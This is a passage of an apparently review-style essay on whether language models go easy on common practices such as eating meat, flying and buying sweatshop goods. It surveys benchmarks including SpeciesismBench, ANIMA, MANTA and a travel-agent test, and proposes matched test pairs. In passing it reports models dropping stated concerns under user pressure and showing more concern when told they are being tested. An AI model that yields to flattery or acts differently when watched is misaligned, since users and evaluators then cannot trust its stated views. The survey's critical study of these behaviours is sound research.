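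| Model | Answering | Comparing two answers | Scoring each answer | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 1% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 18% | 23% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 0% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 0% | 26% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 13% | 30% | 38% |

These are old models, and some of their neutrality came from the prompt. When Radharapu and colleagues stopped offering GPT-4o a neutral option, its share of neutral answers fell from 94% to 78% on these questions and from 78% to 49% on the Social Chemistry rules.

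They interpret the drop between roles as a sign that neutrality in answers is partly a facade. But a judge can prefer one answer without taking a side on the question, because the instructions told judges to consider helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and one answer can be better argued. On whether people should become vegetarian, GPT-4o wrote a balanced answer that called it a personal decision. As a judge, it preferred the case for vegetarianism all three times, partly because that answer cited a dietetic association and the United Nations. This preference goes against the common practice, but it's only one question, and the better sources may explain it.

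Radharapu and colleagues had a model generate 100 questions for a category of harmless matters of taste, then checked them. The questions include whether a cat makes a better pet than a dog, but also whether it is better to travel by train than by plane, whether fashion should put sustainability before affordability, and whether homes should put energy efficiency before looks. A person can prefer trains for the view, so the train question needn't be a moral one. But classing the last three as taste leaves out the reasons people argue about flying, cheap clothes and energy use.

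A benchmark that rewards neutrality doesn't reward the conventional answer, but it can still miss status quo bias. A model that calls eating pork "debatable" and eating dog "wrong" would get full credit if the benchmark included only the pork question. Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that a model shouldn't be neutral on every disputed question, so a researcher would need to compare neutrality across matched pairs of questions instead of counting neutral answers.

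### Using the old material without its answers

The MoralChoice scenarios remain useful for measurements that don't need a right answer. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses all 1,367 of them to measure only how often two AI agents choose the same action. Two agents that choose at random agree about 49% of the time. A researcher studying status quo bias could similarly measure how often one model gives the same verdict on the common and the rare practice in a pair. Many of the scenarios have been public for years and may be in models' training data, so it's safer to change the details. The researcher would also have to write most of the contested practices herself, since the scenarios mainly concern crises and personal conflicts.

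Social Chemistry's rules provide a simple template, a judgement followed by an action. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) found that many situations in the dataset had only a few rules, mostly supporting one side. To address this, it replaced the judgement words with their opposites, so that "It's okay to" becomes "It's wrong to". The same swap turns a rule about buying cheap shirts into a flip pair, and changing the action instead gives the version about a rarer practice. The workers' estimates of agreement can help a researcher choose practices that people dispute. They are less suitable for matching two practices on moral weight, because how common a practice is may have influenced the estimates.

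Researchers should use the labels only to check whether a model can predict what most people would say about a case, not to score the model's own verdict. They can ask for that prediction in a separate session. If the model predicts the label correctly but gives a different verdict, the difference reflects disagreement with the norm rather than a failure to understand it, and a conventional benchmark would have recorded it as an error.

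## Results on food and the use of animals

Several research groups have tested how language models treat animals, and many of the practices in their tests, such as eating meat and wearing leather, are both common and contested. None of these tests varies how common a practice is while holding everything else constant. Their results can therefore fit leniency towards common practices, but they usually fit other explanations too.

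### Recognising speciesism and condemning it

Speciesism means treating an individual worse because of its species. SpeciesismBench, which Jotautaitė and colleagues published in August 2025, tests whether models recognise speciesism and whether they condemn it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the benchmark's 1,003 statements following the researchers' instructions, and three people, one of whom didn't know the hypothesis, checked them. The statements mention 44 species and are mostly casual remarks, such as one from someone pleased with a pair of buffalo-hide boots.

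Seventeen models labelled each statement as speciesist or not, and separately as morally wrong or acceptable. On average, they labelled 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong.

| Model | Called speciesist | Called morally wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 53% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 30% |
| o3-mini | 47% | 23% |
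| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 21% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78% | 19% |

The share that models condemned fell in newer versions, from 47% to 34% to 30% over three versions of Gemini Flash, and from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.

A model can call a remark speciesist but acceptable without contradicting itself. It may judge that the speaker treats buffalo in a way nobody would treat people, and that the differences between the two justify this. The scoring assumes that every statement is wrong, so only a model that condemned all 1,003 would get a perfect score. The 34% therefore measures how far the models agree with the researchers, and a low figure could come from leniency towards common practices or from a considered view that using animals is acceptable.

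Models condemned 28% of the statements about meat, 30% of those about leather, 38% of those about hunting and 49% of those about fur. Jotautaitė and colleagues point out that this order broadly follows Western norms, since many places ban or tightly regulate fur, people argue about hunting and leather, and most people accept meat. The order probably also matches how common each practice is, because most people eat meat and few wear fur.

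But a model could produce the same order without using these numbers. Meat feeds people, while a fur coat has warm substitutes, and leather often comes from animals that farmers would have raised for meat anyway. The benchmark's wording also differs between practices. One hunter enjoys the thrill of the shot, which suggests a pleasure in killing that a remark about soft leather doesn't. A better test would give the same sentence about a warm coat to two speakers, one in sheepskin and one in fox fur, and independently vary how common each material is said to be, as in the 2×2 design described earlier.

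The results by species have the same weakness. Models condemned 69% of the statements about rabbits and 27% of those about sheep. The difference could arise because many people keep rabbits as pets, but if more of the rabbit statements concern fur or laboratory tests, the type of use could also explain it.

### Dogs and pigs in different tasks

The refusal rate of about 95% for cats, dogs and dolphins, mentioned at the start, comes from a smaller experiment by the same team. Four models continued unfinished phrases about killing, processing or eating an animal, five times each. There were only nine prompts about pigs, cows and chickens, and nine about the other three animals. For the farmed animals, the models approved or raised no objection 59.4% of the time on average, although Gemini 1.5 Pro objected to 71% of these prompts. For the others, only a Claude Sonnet model sometimes complied,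 giving instructions for processing a dolphin.

The law and people's affection for pets could again explain the refusals about cats and dogs. Dolphins are a slightly better comparison because hardly anyone keeps them as pets, but they are also legally protected and have a reputation for intelligence. The experiment included no rarely eaten animal that has neither special protection nor many admirers.

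In another task, the researchers asked seven models to choose between saving a dog and saving a pig from two sinking boats, with "can't decide" as a third option. The models mostly expressed no preference, while both adults and children in an earlier study clearly favoured dogs. Versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were tested in both experiments. They refused nearly every prompt about killing or eating a dog, but did not rank a dog's life above a pig's. The refusals may therefore come more from what dog meat is associated with, such as cruelty and illegality, than from a view that dogs matter more. Alternatively, the models may have recognised a published survey and given the answer that sounded fair, since Jotautaitė and colleagues assume that these surveys are in the training data.

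They also compared the models with people on three measures.

| Measure | People | Seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with speciesist statements (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 1.8 to 3.3 |
| Preference for saving humans over dogs (0 = none, 15 = always) | Adults 9.9, children 0.2 | 13.4 to 15.0 |
| Preference for saving humans over pigs (same scale) | Adults 12.3, children 4.6 | 14.3 to 15.0 |
| Medicine for a human or an equally capable chimpanzee (1 = human, 4 = either, 7 = chimpanzee) | 1.7 to 2.1 | 4.0 |
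| Medicine for a less capable human or a more capable chimpanzee (same scale) | 2.7 | 4.0 to 7.0 |

On the first measure, every model was less speciesist than the average person. In the boat scenarios, the models nearly always saved one human rather than 100 animals. But all seven were neutral between a human and a chimpanzee of equal mental capacity, and five preferred a more capable chimpanzee to a less capable human. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models give weight to mental capacity rather than to species. They add that mentioning capacity so prominently may have caused the models to rely on it.

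If models give most weight to capacity, that counts against the idea that they simply repeat what most people think, since people favoured the human in every chimpanzee case. This wouldn't rule out leniency towards common practices, since choosing whom to rescue isn't one. The boat cases also provide little evidence about dogs and pigs. Adults favoured humans over pigs more strongly than over dogs, but most models favoured humans over both as strongly as the scale allowed, so they couldn't show the same difference.

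### AnimalHarmBench and ANIMA

The first AnimalHarmBench, from 2025, scored how far a model's answers raised or lowered the risk of harm to animals. According to *AnimalHarmBench 2.0*, Sentient Futures' announcement of the successor benchmark, this scoring itself had a status quo bias. It penalised answers that could help someone break the law, even to rescue animals, but treated intensive farming and other legal practices as neutral. A model could score well by refusing to engage or by deferring to existing law.

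The second version, since renamed ANIMA, began with 26 questions and now has 115. A model judge gives each answer a pass or fail on whichever of 13 criteria apply to it. The criteria include:

- considering the interests of animals that may be sentient
- offering less harmful alternatives that cost little
- caring more about severe harms and larger numbers of animals
- admitting uncertainty
- not extending moral concern to things that plainly can't feel

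Two others directly concern common practices. An answer fails "Prejudice avoidance" if it gives some animals less care because of their species, familiarity or typical use. "Contextual welfare salience" tests whether the model identifies large-scale harm to animals when the user hasn't mentioned it.

In the first published results, GPT-4.1 scored 0.72 out of 1, Grok 4 Fast 0.70 and Claude Haiku 4.5 0.65. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scored 0.555. After further training on about 3,000 synthetic documents, its score rose to 0.723, higher than the other three models' scores.

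In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a model on documents that resembled institutional reports and described AI systems that become more considerate of animals as they become more helpful and honest. None of the documents told the model that it should care about animals. The model scored 77% on ANIMA, compared with 40% for one trained on questions about animals paired with compassionate answers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh work at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), which helped develop the benchmark.

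The documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text as the questions, so the comparison doesn't test format alone. The same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrote the documents and judged the answers, so its judgements may have been biased towards phrases from its own writing. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also developed the questions alongside their training experiments. The gain had disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

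The experiment showed that a small amount of text can change how a model treats animals by default, even without instructions. This is relevant to status quo bias because it makes it more plausible that ordinary text, which includes thousands of uncritical pork recipes, helped set the original default. The experiment doesn't prove this, because it didn't remove any ordinary text.

An outside reviewer checked whether ANIMA scores track the risk to animals, using an open model called Qwen3-32B. Told to be an "orthodox Cartesian dualist", for whom animals are machines without minds, the model scored about 0.56. Told to be an antispeciesist, it scored about 0.84. With no such instruction it scored 0.79. The order is right, but the extremes are close together and the ordinary model is surprisingly near the top:

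(0.79 − 0.56) ÷ (0.84 − 0.56) ≈ 0.82

The unmodified model thus scored 82% of the way from the worst condition to the best, yet when a user praised a pigskin jacket, it congratulated the user and explained how well the leather lasts. One reason may be that the criteria are so strict. An answer about whether a caged pet bird is happy earns full marks only if it also cites evidence that birds are sentient, so even a very considerate reply can lose a third of its score.

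This check used one model, and its figures aren't directly comparable with the others if the judges differed. Still, it suggests that ANIMA scores are better for showing the direction of a change than its size. A rise from 0.65 to 0.72 probably means that a model mentions animals' interests more often, but a score of 0.79 doesn't mean that it has nearly stopped treating the use of animals as normal.

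### The latest standings

CaML launched a public leaderboard, CompassionBench, in February 2026. In its funding proposal, *Open Welfare Alignment Evals for Frontier Models*, CaML aims to test each major model within days of release, with GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as judges. The leaderboard's makers report in Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* that Claude Opus 4.6 came first on ANIMA, although its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had come last. They also report that some small "mini" models beat much more capable ones.

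The makers think Opus 4.6 improved because Anthropic's constitution for it mentions harm to non-human animals. This is a reasonable guess, but two versions of a model differ in many ways, and nobody has tested the same model with and without that passage.

They also report that nearly all models did worse when animal welfare conflicted with cultural or religious practices, and when the questions were in languages other than English. Either deference to custom or a policy of not criticising people's religion would produce the first result. The two differ because the policy would apply even to a rite that only a few hundred people perform. Poor command of the language may explain part of the second result. The outside reviewer found that the main problem in Qwen3-32B's worst answers to the multilingual questions was its weak grasp of languages such as Tibetan and Icelandic.

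MORU, CaML's companion benchmark to ANIMA, covers humans, aliens and digital minds, and ranks models in much the same order. The makers infer that compassion is a general trait. The rankings could also be similar because both benchmarks reward long, careful answers, since Sentient Futures acknowledges that ANIMA penalises short ones.

### Whether stated concern survives an argument

ANIMA looks at one answer at a time. In a real conversation the user can push back, and one of the easiest replies to a remark about animal suffering is that nobody else worries about it. Luong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?*, built a benchmark called MANTA from 1,088 conversations of five turns each:

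1. The user asks a practical question that involves an animal's welfare without mentioning it, such as which anti-bark collar to buy.
2. The user brings up welfare and invites the model to take a position.
3. In each of the last three turns, the user argues against the concern for welfare.

The five kinds of argument appeal to the majority (social pressure), tradition (cultural), cost (economic), how little one decision matters (pragmatic), and doubts about whether the animal feels anything (epistemic). In a given scenario, every model faces the same plan of arguments. A model judge scores, from 0 to 1, whether the first answer raises animal welfare unprompted and whether the model maintains its concern in the last three.

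| Model | Raises welfare unprompted | Maintains it under pressure | Conversations in which it lost ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.42 | 53% |
| Mistral Small | 0.37 | 0.39 | 59% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.40 | 0.31 | 49% |

A model "lost ground" if its score fell by more than 0.1 between the first and last rounds of pressure. The models' ranking on raising animal welfare concerns unprompted predicts their ranking on maintaining those concerns under pressure fairly well but not perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ranked fifth of the seven models on raising them and last on maintaining them.

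Social pressure was the most effective kind, with an average score of 0.43, compared with 0.45 for economic pressure and 0.60 for epistemic pressure. A typical line is "Most people don't agonize over this, isn't it a bit extreme?" Nothing else in these benchmarks comes closer to a statement that a practice is common, and the models gave way to it. But the user also accuses the model of being extreme, and describes what people worry about rather than what they do. Economic pressure was also almost as effective. To isolate the appeal to the majority, a researcher would need one version in which the user calls the concern extreme without mentioning anyone else, and another in which most people share the concern.

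The scores also differed by type of animal, averaging 0.60 for companion animals, 0.52 for wild animals, 0.46 for farmed animals and 0.40 for invertebrates, in line with research on people. But the conversations differed too. A dog owner choosing a collar and a dairy farmer deciding when to take calves from their mothers face different costs and customs. When Luong and colleagues changed only the animal in a scenario, the average difference was 0.027, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance. This test doesn't settle how much the animal itself affects the score, because they swapped in only animals that suited the scene, such as crayfish for shrimp.

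The researchers call the score under pressure "value stability", which is slightly misleading. They show the judge the conversation only from the third turn on, and tell it to give 0 if the model never mentions animal welfare. A model that defended chicken farming in the second turn and kept to that position would score close to 0. The lower score for farmed animals may therefore mean that models showed less concern for them from the start, rather than that they dropped it more readily. Luong and colleagues favour a similar explanation, because the gap between companion animals and invertebrates was about the same under every kind of pressure.

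Three expert reviewers scored 40 of the conversations to check the judge. Their scores for how models responded under pressure had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the judge's scores, which were 0.27 higher on average. The reviewers agreed even less with one another, at 0.21. Luong and colleagues mainly blame one harsh reviewer and insufficient practice with the criteria. Insufficient practice is the better explanation, because a consistently harsh reviewer still ranks the answers in the same order. If experts can't agree on what counts as giving way, small differences between models or animals don't mean much.

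### When nobody mentions the animals

Models increasingly act for users as well as advising them. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that had tools to search for, check and buy tickets. The customer asked for an exciting experience in a particular place and never mentioned animals. In Seville, for example, the agent found seven options, including a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, a flamenco show and a rooftop tour of the cathedral. The researchers wrote the listings so that the option they classed as harmful would match the request best.

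The Travel Agent Compassion (TAC) benchmark has 13 scenarios, each in four versions that change the prices, the ratings or the order of the options. Each model ran through every version three times. A program, rather than a model judge, checks what the agent bought. An agent that picked at random would avoid the harmful options 65% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 64.7% of the time, which is no different from chance. The other nine models did significantly worse. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 avoided them only 19% of the time, DeepSeek V4 Flash 21%, and the rest between 23% and 40%.

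Random choice is a strange standard for a travel agent, though. An agent that ignored animal welfare and always booked the closest match would score about 0%, because the closest match is always the harmful option. A score of 40% could mean that the agent often let welfare outweigh the match. Brazilek and colleagues recognise this and plan to find out what human travel agents would book. They could also add scenarios in which a harmless option is the closest match, and measure how much the presence of an animal changes the agent's choice.

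The differences between scenarios are more relevant to status quo bias. The agents avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but avoided a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They avoided elephant rides in Thailand 45% of the time and camel rides in Morocco 2%. They also almost never avoided horse-drawn carriages in New York or the Melbourne Cup, a horse race. Brazilek and colleagues observe that the activities with the lowest avoidance rates are thoroughly normal where they take place.

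They tested this idea by measuring what share of the public discussion of each activity concerns animal welfare, using web searches, news articles and Wikipedia. The larger that share was, the more often the agents avoided the activity, with a rank correlation of 0.58 (*p* = 0.039). The total amount of criticism predicted the choices less well, with a correlation of 0.30, which could be due to chance. For example, Orlando's marine parks attract plenty of criticism, but even more of the text about them covers tickets and opening times.

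One would expect this if models learn from their training text which activities to think twice about. But critics may also write most about the activities that harm animals most, in which case the agents could be responding to the harm. The correlation is based on 13 activities. Wikipedia alone predicts the choices as well as the three sources combined, while news coverage hardly predicts them at all. The measure captures how much people criticise an activity rather than how many people do it.

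The models could take welfare into account when given a reason to. In a second condition, the agent worked for a travel company whose brand favours trips that are good for "the people, animals, and places" they affect. The prompt named no particular activity. The rate of avoiding harm rose in all ten models, by 17 to 77 percentage points and by 48 on average. It reached 94% for Claude Opus 4.8 but only 54% for GPT-4.1. The low scores in the first condition therefore don't come from ignorance about bullfights. The increase could reflect an existing concern for animals that the brand prompted, or just obedience to an employer's stated values.

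A Gemini model checked all 3,120 transcripts and found no sign that an agent had recognised the test, but it could detect only what the agents wrote down. In MANTA, Luong and colleagues told three models that they were taking part in a benchmark, and the models' unprompted concern for animals rose by 0.05 on average.

### Predicting what people like

In *What Can Large Language Models Do for Sustainable Food?*, Thomas, Yee and colleagues (2025) report an "omnivore bias" that is easy to confuse with leniency towards eating meat. They asked six models to predict which recipe people preferred in each of 500 pairs from a cooking website. The recipes in each pair had similar ingredients but clearly different average ratings. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

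The model did best when both recipes contained meat or fish, at 71%, and no better than guessing when only one did, at 51%. Thomas and colleagues conclude that models favour the non-vegetarian recipe more often than people do. The correct answers come from ratings, so scoring the test requires no moral view. Favouring the non-vegetarian recipe too often would be a mistake about taste, and a model could make it and still judge that eating meat is wrong.

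The evidence for the direction of the mistake is also shaky. For the pairs with one vegetarian recipe, the paper gives GPT-4o's accuracy as 54% when people preferred the vegetarian recipe and 66% when they preferred the other. Both figures are higher than the 51% accuracy it gives for all such pairs, which is impossible if they describe the same pairs. The figures for three of the other five models have the same problem.

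In a different task, the models departed from the status quo when the instructions gave them a reason to. Thomas and colleagues asked them to redesign a restaurant menu so that customers' choices would produce 75% less greenhouse gas while leaving the customers just as satisfied. The models that produced a usable menu removed all the meat, and people who chose from o1-preview's version were less satisfied than those who saw the original menu.

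### Whose moral view sets the score

Apart from the recipe test, all these benchmarks depend on someone's view of how a model should treat animals. The UK AI Security Institute's *TAC*, which lists the travel test in the institute's public collection, states that agents "should intrinsically avoid harmful options". A person who sees nothing wrong with a carriage ride in New York could reply that the agent did its job by booking one, and that a low score shows only that the model disagrees with the people who wrote the test.

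A reader of Sentient Futures' announcement raised a similar objection to ANIMA. One question is whether to save a farmed pig or a wild boar. Claude Haiku chose the boar, because farmers can breed another pig whereas losing the boar harms an ecosystem, and the judge failed the answer for prejudice. The reader couldn't see what was prejudiced about it, and added that species can be sensible to consider when choosing between, say, an octopus and a shrimp, since it correlates with much that matters morally. One of the developers replied that the criterion is especially important because many AI systems rank dogs above pigs "for no good reason", and that people have no good reason either. That may be true, but it assumes an answer to the dispute over whether companionship gives dogs a special claim.

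The developers concede part of the objection. *The Case for Animal-Friendly AI* (2024), which describes a forerunner of these tests, acknowledges that the ethical perspectives in its experiment came from one philosophical tradition. Brazilek and colleagues classified the activities in TAC themselves, using published welfare criteria, and accept that reasonable people disagree about camel treks and horse-drawn carriages. They plan to have tourism and welfare researchers classify the activities independently. Luong and colleagues published their scoring rules so that people with other moral views can rescore the answers.

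A related worry is that training models to score well would make them preach. CaML replies in the Faunalytics article that more compassionate models give gentler and more thoughtful answers, and that developers can correct any excess in later training. Luong and colleagues also don't want a model to bring up welfare in every conversation, and their example of what to avoid is a lecture in reply to a question about seasoning chicken soup. But their published instructions for the judge don't deduct points for such a lecture, and they reserve the highest score for answers that make welfare central. ANIMA's developers have also given conflicting accounts of whether to aim for a perfect score. Sentient Futures explains that some of the 13 criteria conflict, so no perfect score exists to aim for, while the Faunalytics article calls a perfect score "both desirable and achievable".

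The best reply to the objection is that every scored moral benchmark has this problem. Scoring against consensus labels, for example, treats the majority's moral view as correct. The assumptions in a benchmark written by animal advocates are at least easy to spot.

Testing for status quo bias doesn't require accepting those assumptions, because the evidence is the difference between cases. Someone who thinks camel rides and elephant rides are equally harmless can reject both of TAC's labels and still wonder why the agents avoided the elephant ride so much more often. Perhaps trainers treat elephants worse, camel rides seem more ordinary, or the camel ride matched its customer's request more closely.

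## Labour conditions and energy use

Researchers have tested models on questions about animals far more than on questions about cheap clothes, low pay, unsafe work, flying, driving or heating. On labour and energy use, they have mostly asked models to give policy advice, say whether they agree with survey statements, or choose between products. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how models judge a common practice and a rare one that does similar harm, so the existing results are only indirect evidence about status quo bias.

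### Cautious answers about the environment

Hamish van der Ven, who studies sustainable business at the University of British Columbia, and his colleagues published an early study, *Does artificial intelligence bias perceptions of environmental challenges?*, in December 2024. Anthropocene's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* (2025) describes their method. The team wrote 14 prompts about what environmental problems are, what causes them and what might solve them. Three researchers separately put each prompt to ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude Instant and Claude 2 for each of nine problems, including climate change, soil erosion and plastic in the sea, which produced 1,512 answers (14 × 3 × 4 × 9). The team coded the answers for biases taken from earlier research and counted how often particular words appeared.

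The chatbots mostly proposed modest measures, such as cleaner technology and public education. They blamed governments far more often than businesses and largely overlooked investors. The newer chatbots were as biased as the older ones, though all four are now long out of date. The word counts are a rough measure of blame, because a sentence such as "Governments let the oil companies do this" mentions each group once and doesn't show which is more to blame.

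Preferring gradual policies is different from excusing a practice. Pennsylvania's 1780 abolition law condemned slavery in its preamble but ended it slowly, freeing children born to enslaved mothers only when they turned 28. Sweden, by contrast, switched from driving on the left to the right in a single night in 1967, and nobody had to think driving on the left was morally wrong. A chatbot that recommends a slowly rising tax on jet fuel may therefore judge frequent flying harshly, mildly or not at all.

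A critic could also object to the baseline for judging bias. In UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, van der Ven calls incremental solutions "drastically out of sync" with the time left to avert environmental crises. He considers the chatbots biased for avoiding proposals to dismantle colonialism or rethink endless economic growth. But informed people disagree about whether ending growth would help, and many favour carbon taxes and cheaper solar panels, so a chatbot that mainly mentions these may be fairly summarising expert advice.

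Supporting the charge of bias requires an estimate of how often an unbiased chatbot would mention ending economic growth. It would also help to know whether the chatbots leave out radical proposals from the other side, such as abolishing environmental regulators. If they omit both kinds, general caution explains the answers better than leniency towards business does.

### Staying the course, and greener than the public

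A more recent result looks much more like status quo bias. DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, reports that across 28,800 prompts, models were 7.5 times as likely to advise "stay the course" as "change" (88% against 12%, if every answer was one or the other). They showed this pattern even when the existing course was bad for the climate. However, the result concerns the advice models give rather than their moral judgments.

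*Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) gives almost the opposite impression. The study put questions from a German environmental survey to 31 models and compared their answers with those of 2,552 people. Nineteen models scored higher than the average German on both emotional concern about the environment and beliefs about protecting it, and only four scored lower on both. The models' answers also included advice on how much the user should fly, drive, heat and eat meat. Following this advice would save from under 1 to about 5 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, so the models weren't simply endorsing what most Germans do.

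The two results may be compatible. Most of the German questions don't say what the user does now, so there is no existing habit for a model to favour. Two of the statements, "I should obtain green electricity" and "I should switch to green electricity", differ in this respect, and a model that agreed more with the first would show a slight preference for leaving things alone. Kunkel and colleagues report only the combined savings from all the recommendations, which can't reveal this, and they don't give separate results for flying, driving or heating. All nine agree-or-disagree statements about behaviour also favour the greener option, so a model that tends to agree with everything would appear to favour it too.

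The answers to Kunkel and colleagues' questions about the price of carbon may also show status quo bias. When asked what emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide should cost, most models gave figures between €50 and €200. The German Environment Agency estimates the damage at €300 per tonne. Eleven models put both the damage and the proper price at €100 or less, roughly in line with the 2025 average permit price of €73 in the European Union's carbon market. These models may have treated the existing price as the right one. But damage estimates vary with the weight given to future generations, and Kunkel and colleagues warn that models handle such numbers poorly.

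Other work also suggests that models don't just repeat majority opinion. *AI and Climate Change Discourse* (2025) found that models' answers sometimes differed markedly from majority opinion in a United Nations survey. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' preferences about environmental and social standards in investing were highly uniform, whereas people's varied.

A user's apparent opinions can distort any of these measurements. Kunkel and colleagues added a sentence such as "I am the CFO of a large corporation" to the prompt. Across six such roles, Claude Sonnet 4.6's position on the two 0-to-10 attitude scales moved by an average of 1.9 points, and GPT-5.2's by 0.7. Euronews' *Can you trust AI on climate?* (2026) reports that chatbots give way on climate when users push back. A user who mentions booking a flight reveals something about her views, so the user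 in the rare case should sound equally committed.

### Choosing a flight

Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, gave 30 small tasks to six models from 2024 or earlier and to 100 Americans. One task was to choose among four return flights from New York to Los Angeles. The flight with the lowest emissions, 410 kg of carbon dioxide, cost more than the cheapest one, which emitted 450 kg. Of the people, 28% chose the lowest-emission flight. Llama 3 and Claude chose it about half the time, and the other four models chose it between 0% and 17% of the time.

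A model's rejection of the greener flight isn't good evidence that it disregards the climate. In one version of the prompt, the greener flight cost $440 and the cheapest cost $400, so the traveller would pay $40 to avoid 40 kg of emissions. That is $1,000 a tonne, more than three times the German damage estimate. She could do far more good by spending the $40 on something else. Listing the flights in a different order also changed the models' choices substantially.

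When asked how to get from New York to Boston, the models always recommended the train. Among the people asked, 60% chose the train and 21% chose a plane. The train is convenient on that route as well as green. Neither task gave the models a chance to question whether to make the trip at all, which is where a tendency to treat flying as normal would show.

That kind of silence could leave users poorly informed. In *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*, Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,201 people who were worried about the climate and had some of them discuss what to do about it with a chatbot. An ordinary chatbot didn't improve their knowledge of which actions cut emissions most, but one given emissions data and told to personalise its advice did.

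### What models write about sweatshops

There is even less evidence on labour. In the same set of everyday tasks, the models had to add a tip to a restaurant bill. People added 19.1% on average and GPT-3.5 added only 9.0%, with the other models in between. Waiters in the United States depend on tips, so GPT-3.5 departed from custom in a way that would leave a low-paid worker with less money, though bad arithmetic may explain the low figure.

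For *VAL-Bench*, Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) took about 115,000 public controversies from Wikipedia and wrote two prompts for each, one for each side. On sweatshops, one prompt asks the model to explain why it believes they harm workers overall, and the other asks why it believes they are necessary and even beneficial in poor countries. Both replies in one pair condemned sweatshops. In another pair, the first reply said that sweatshops trap workers in exploitation, and the second called them a stepping stone out of extreme poverty.

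A model judge rated how much each pair of replies agreed, from −2 to 2, and the researchers rescaled the average to run from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68, GPT-4o 25 and GPT-5 Chat 19. These scores cover all the controversies, not just labour. In practice the scale is narrower than 0 to 100, because replies written to be consistent averaged only 82. A low score may partly reflect a model following instructions, since the prompts tell it which view to explain.

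A high score doesn't rule out status quo bias either, because a model that defended sweatshops in both replies would count as perfectly consistent. Gupta and colleagues' prompts could still help detect the bias if a researcher wrote a second version about a workshop in the reader's own country. If a model readily praised the foreign factory but refused to praise the local one, status quo bias might explain the difference.

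### A test pair for labour

Suppose a woman in Ohio buys shirts from a factory in Bangladesh, where a seamstress works sixty hours a week behind a locked fire door for a wage that barely covers food and rent. Another woman employs a seamstress for the same hours, also behind a locked door, in a workshop behind her house. The researcher asks the model in separate sessions how wrong each woman's conduct is.

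Matching the pay is harder than matching the hours. Bangladesh set its minimum wage for garment workers at 12,500 taka a month from December 2023, then about $113, which is too little to live on in Ohio. Matching what the wages buy is fairer, but it can make the second seamstress's job illegal. If food and rent in Ohio cost $1,000 a month, she would earn about $3.85 an hour, well below the federal minimum of $7.25.

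Philosophers disagree about whether such jobs wrong the people who do them. Matt Zwolinski defended workers' freedom to accept them in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (2007). In outline, he argued:

1. Most sweatshop workers choose their jobs, although they have few options.
2. Their choice is strong evidence that they prefer the job to those options.
3. Taking the job away would therefore probably harm them, and would also override their decision.
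4. Other things being equal, it is wrong to harm people or override their decisions.
5. So, other things being equal, it is wrong to take such jobs away.

The conclusion is about bans and boycotts, and it could be true even if the factory owner mistreats the workers, so a model's advice against a boycott doesn't necessarily imply approval of the factory. The same reasoning applies to the seamstress in Ohio, who also chose her job. Anyone who uses it to excuse only the foreign factory has to explain why her choice counts for less.

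Jeremy Snyder replies in *Needs Exploitation* (2008) that the general duty to help people in need normally leaves us free to decide whom to help, but employing someone who depends on the job turns it into a specific duty to that person. The employer must give up as much of the gain as is reasonable until the worker can reach a decent minimum standard of living. On this view, the worker's consent doesn't settle the matter. Denis Arnold and Norman Bowie argued in 2003 that respect for workers requires companies to make sure their suppliers obey local labour law, meet basic safety standards and pay a living wage.

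Another reply is that accepting a job doesn't show a preference for every part of it. The seamstress would presumably rather have the same job with the door unlocked. Benjamin Powell and Zwolinski answer that safety costs money, and that very poor workers may prefer to receive that money as wages. This could be a good argument about ventilation or shorter shifts, but it is a weak one about the locked door, because somebody only has to unlock it.

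The factual claim that sweatshops benefit workers is also disputed. In a 2018 study, Christopher Blattman and Stefan Dercon randomly offered factory jobs to some applicants at five Ethiopian firms. The jobs hardly raised incomes, because the other applicants found informal work that paid better by the hour. Most of those hired soon quit because they found the work unpleasant and risky. This counts against the claim that a sweatshop job is usually a poor worker's best option. But workers also left jobs they disliked, which fits Zwolinski's view that those who stay have reasons to.

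The test pair has a flaw, because the duty Snyder argues for applies to employers and only the woman with the workshop is one. A model could judge her more harshly for that reason, even without status quo bias. The table lists this and other differences between the cases, and how to remove them.

| Difference | Why it could matter | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| One woman buys, the other employs | Employers may owe their workers more than customers do | Both buy shirts, one of them from a workshop across town |
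| Ohio offers other jobs | Losing this one would cost the seamstress less | The town has no other work for her |
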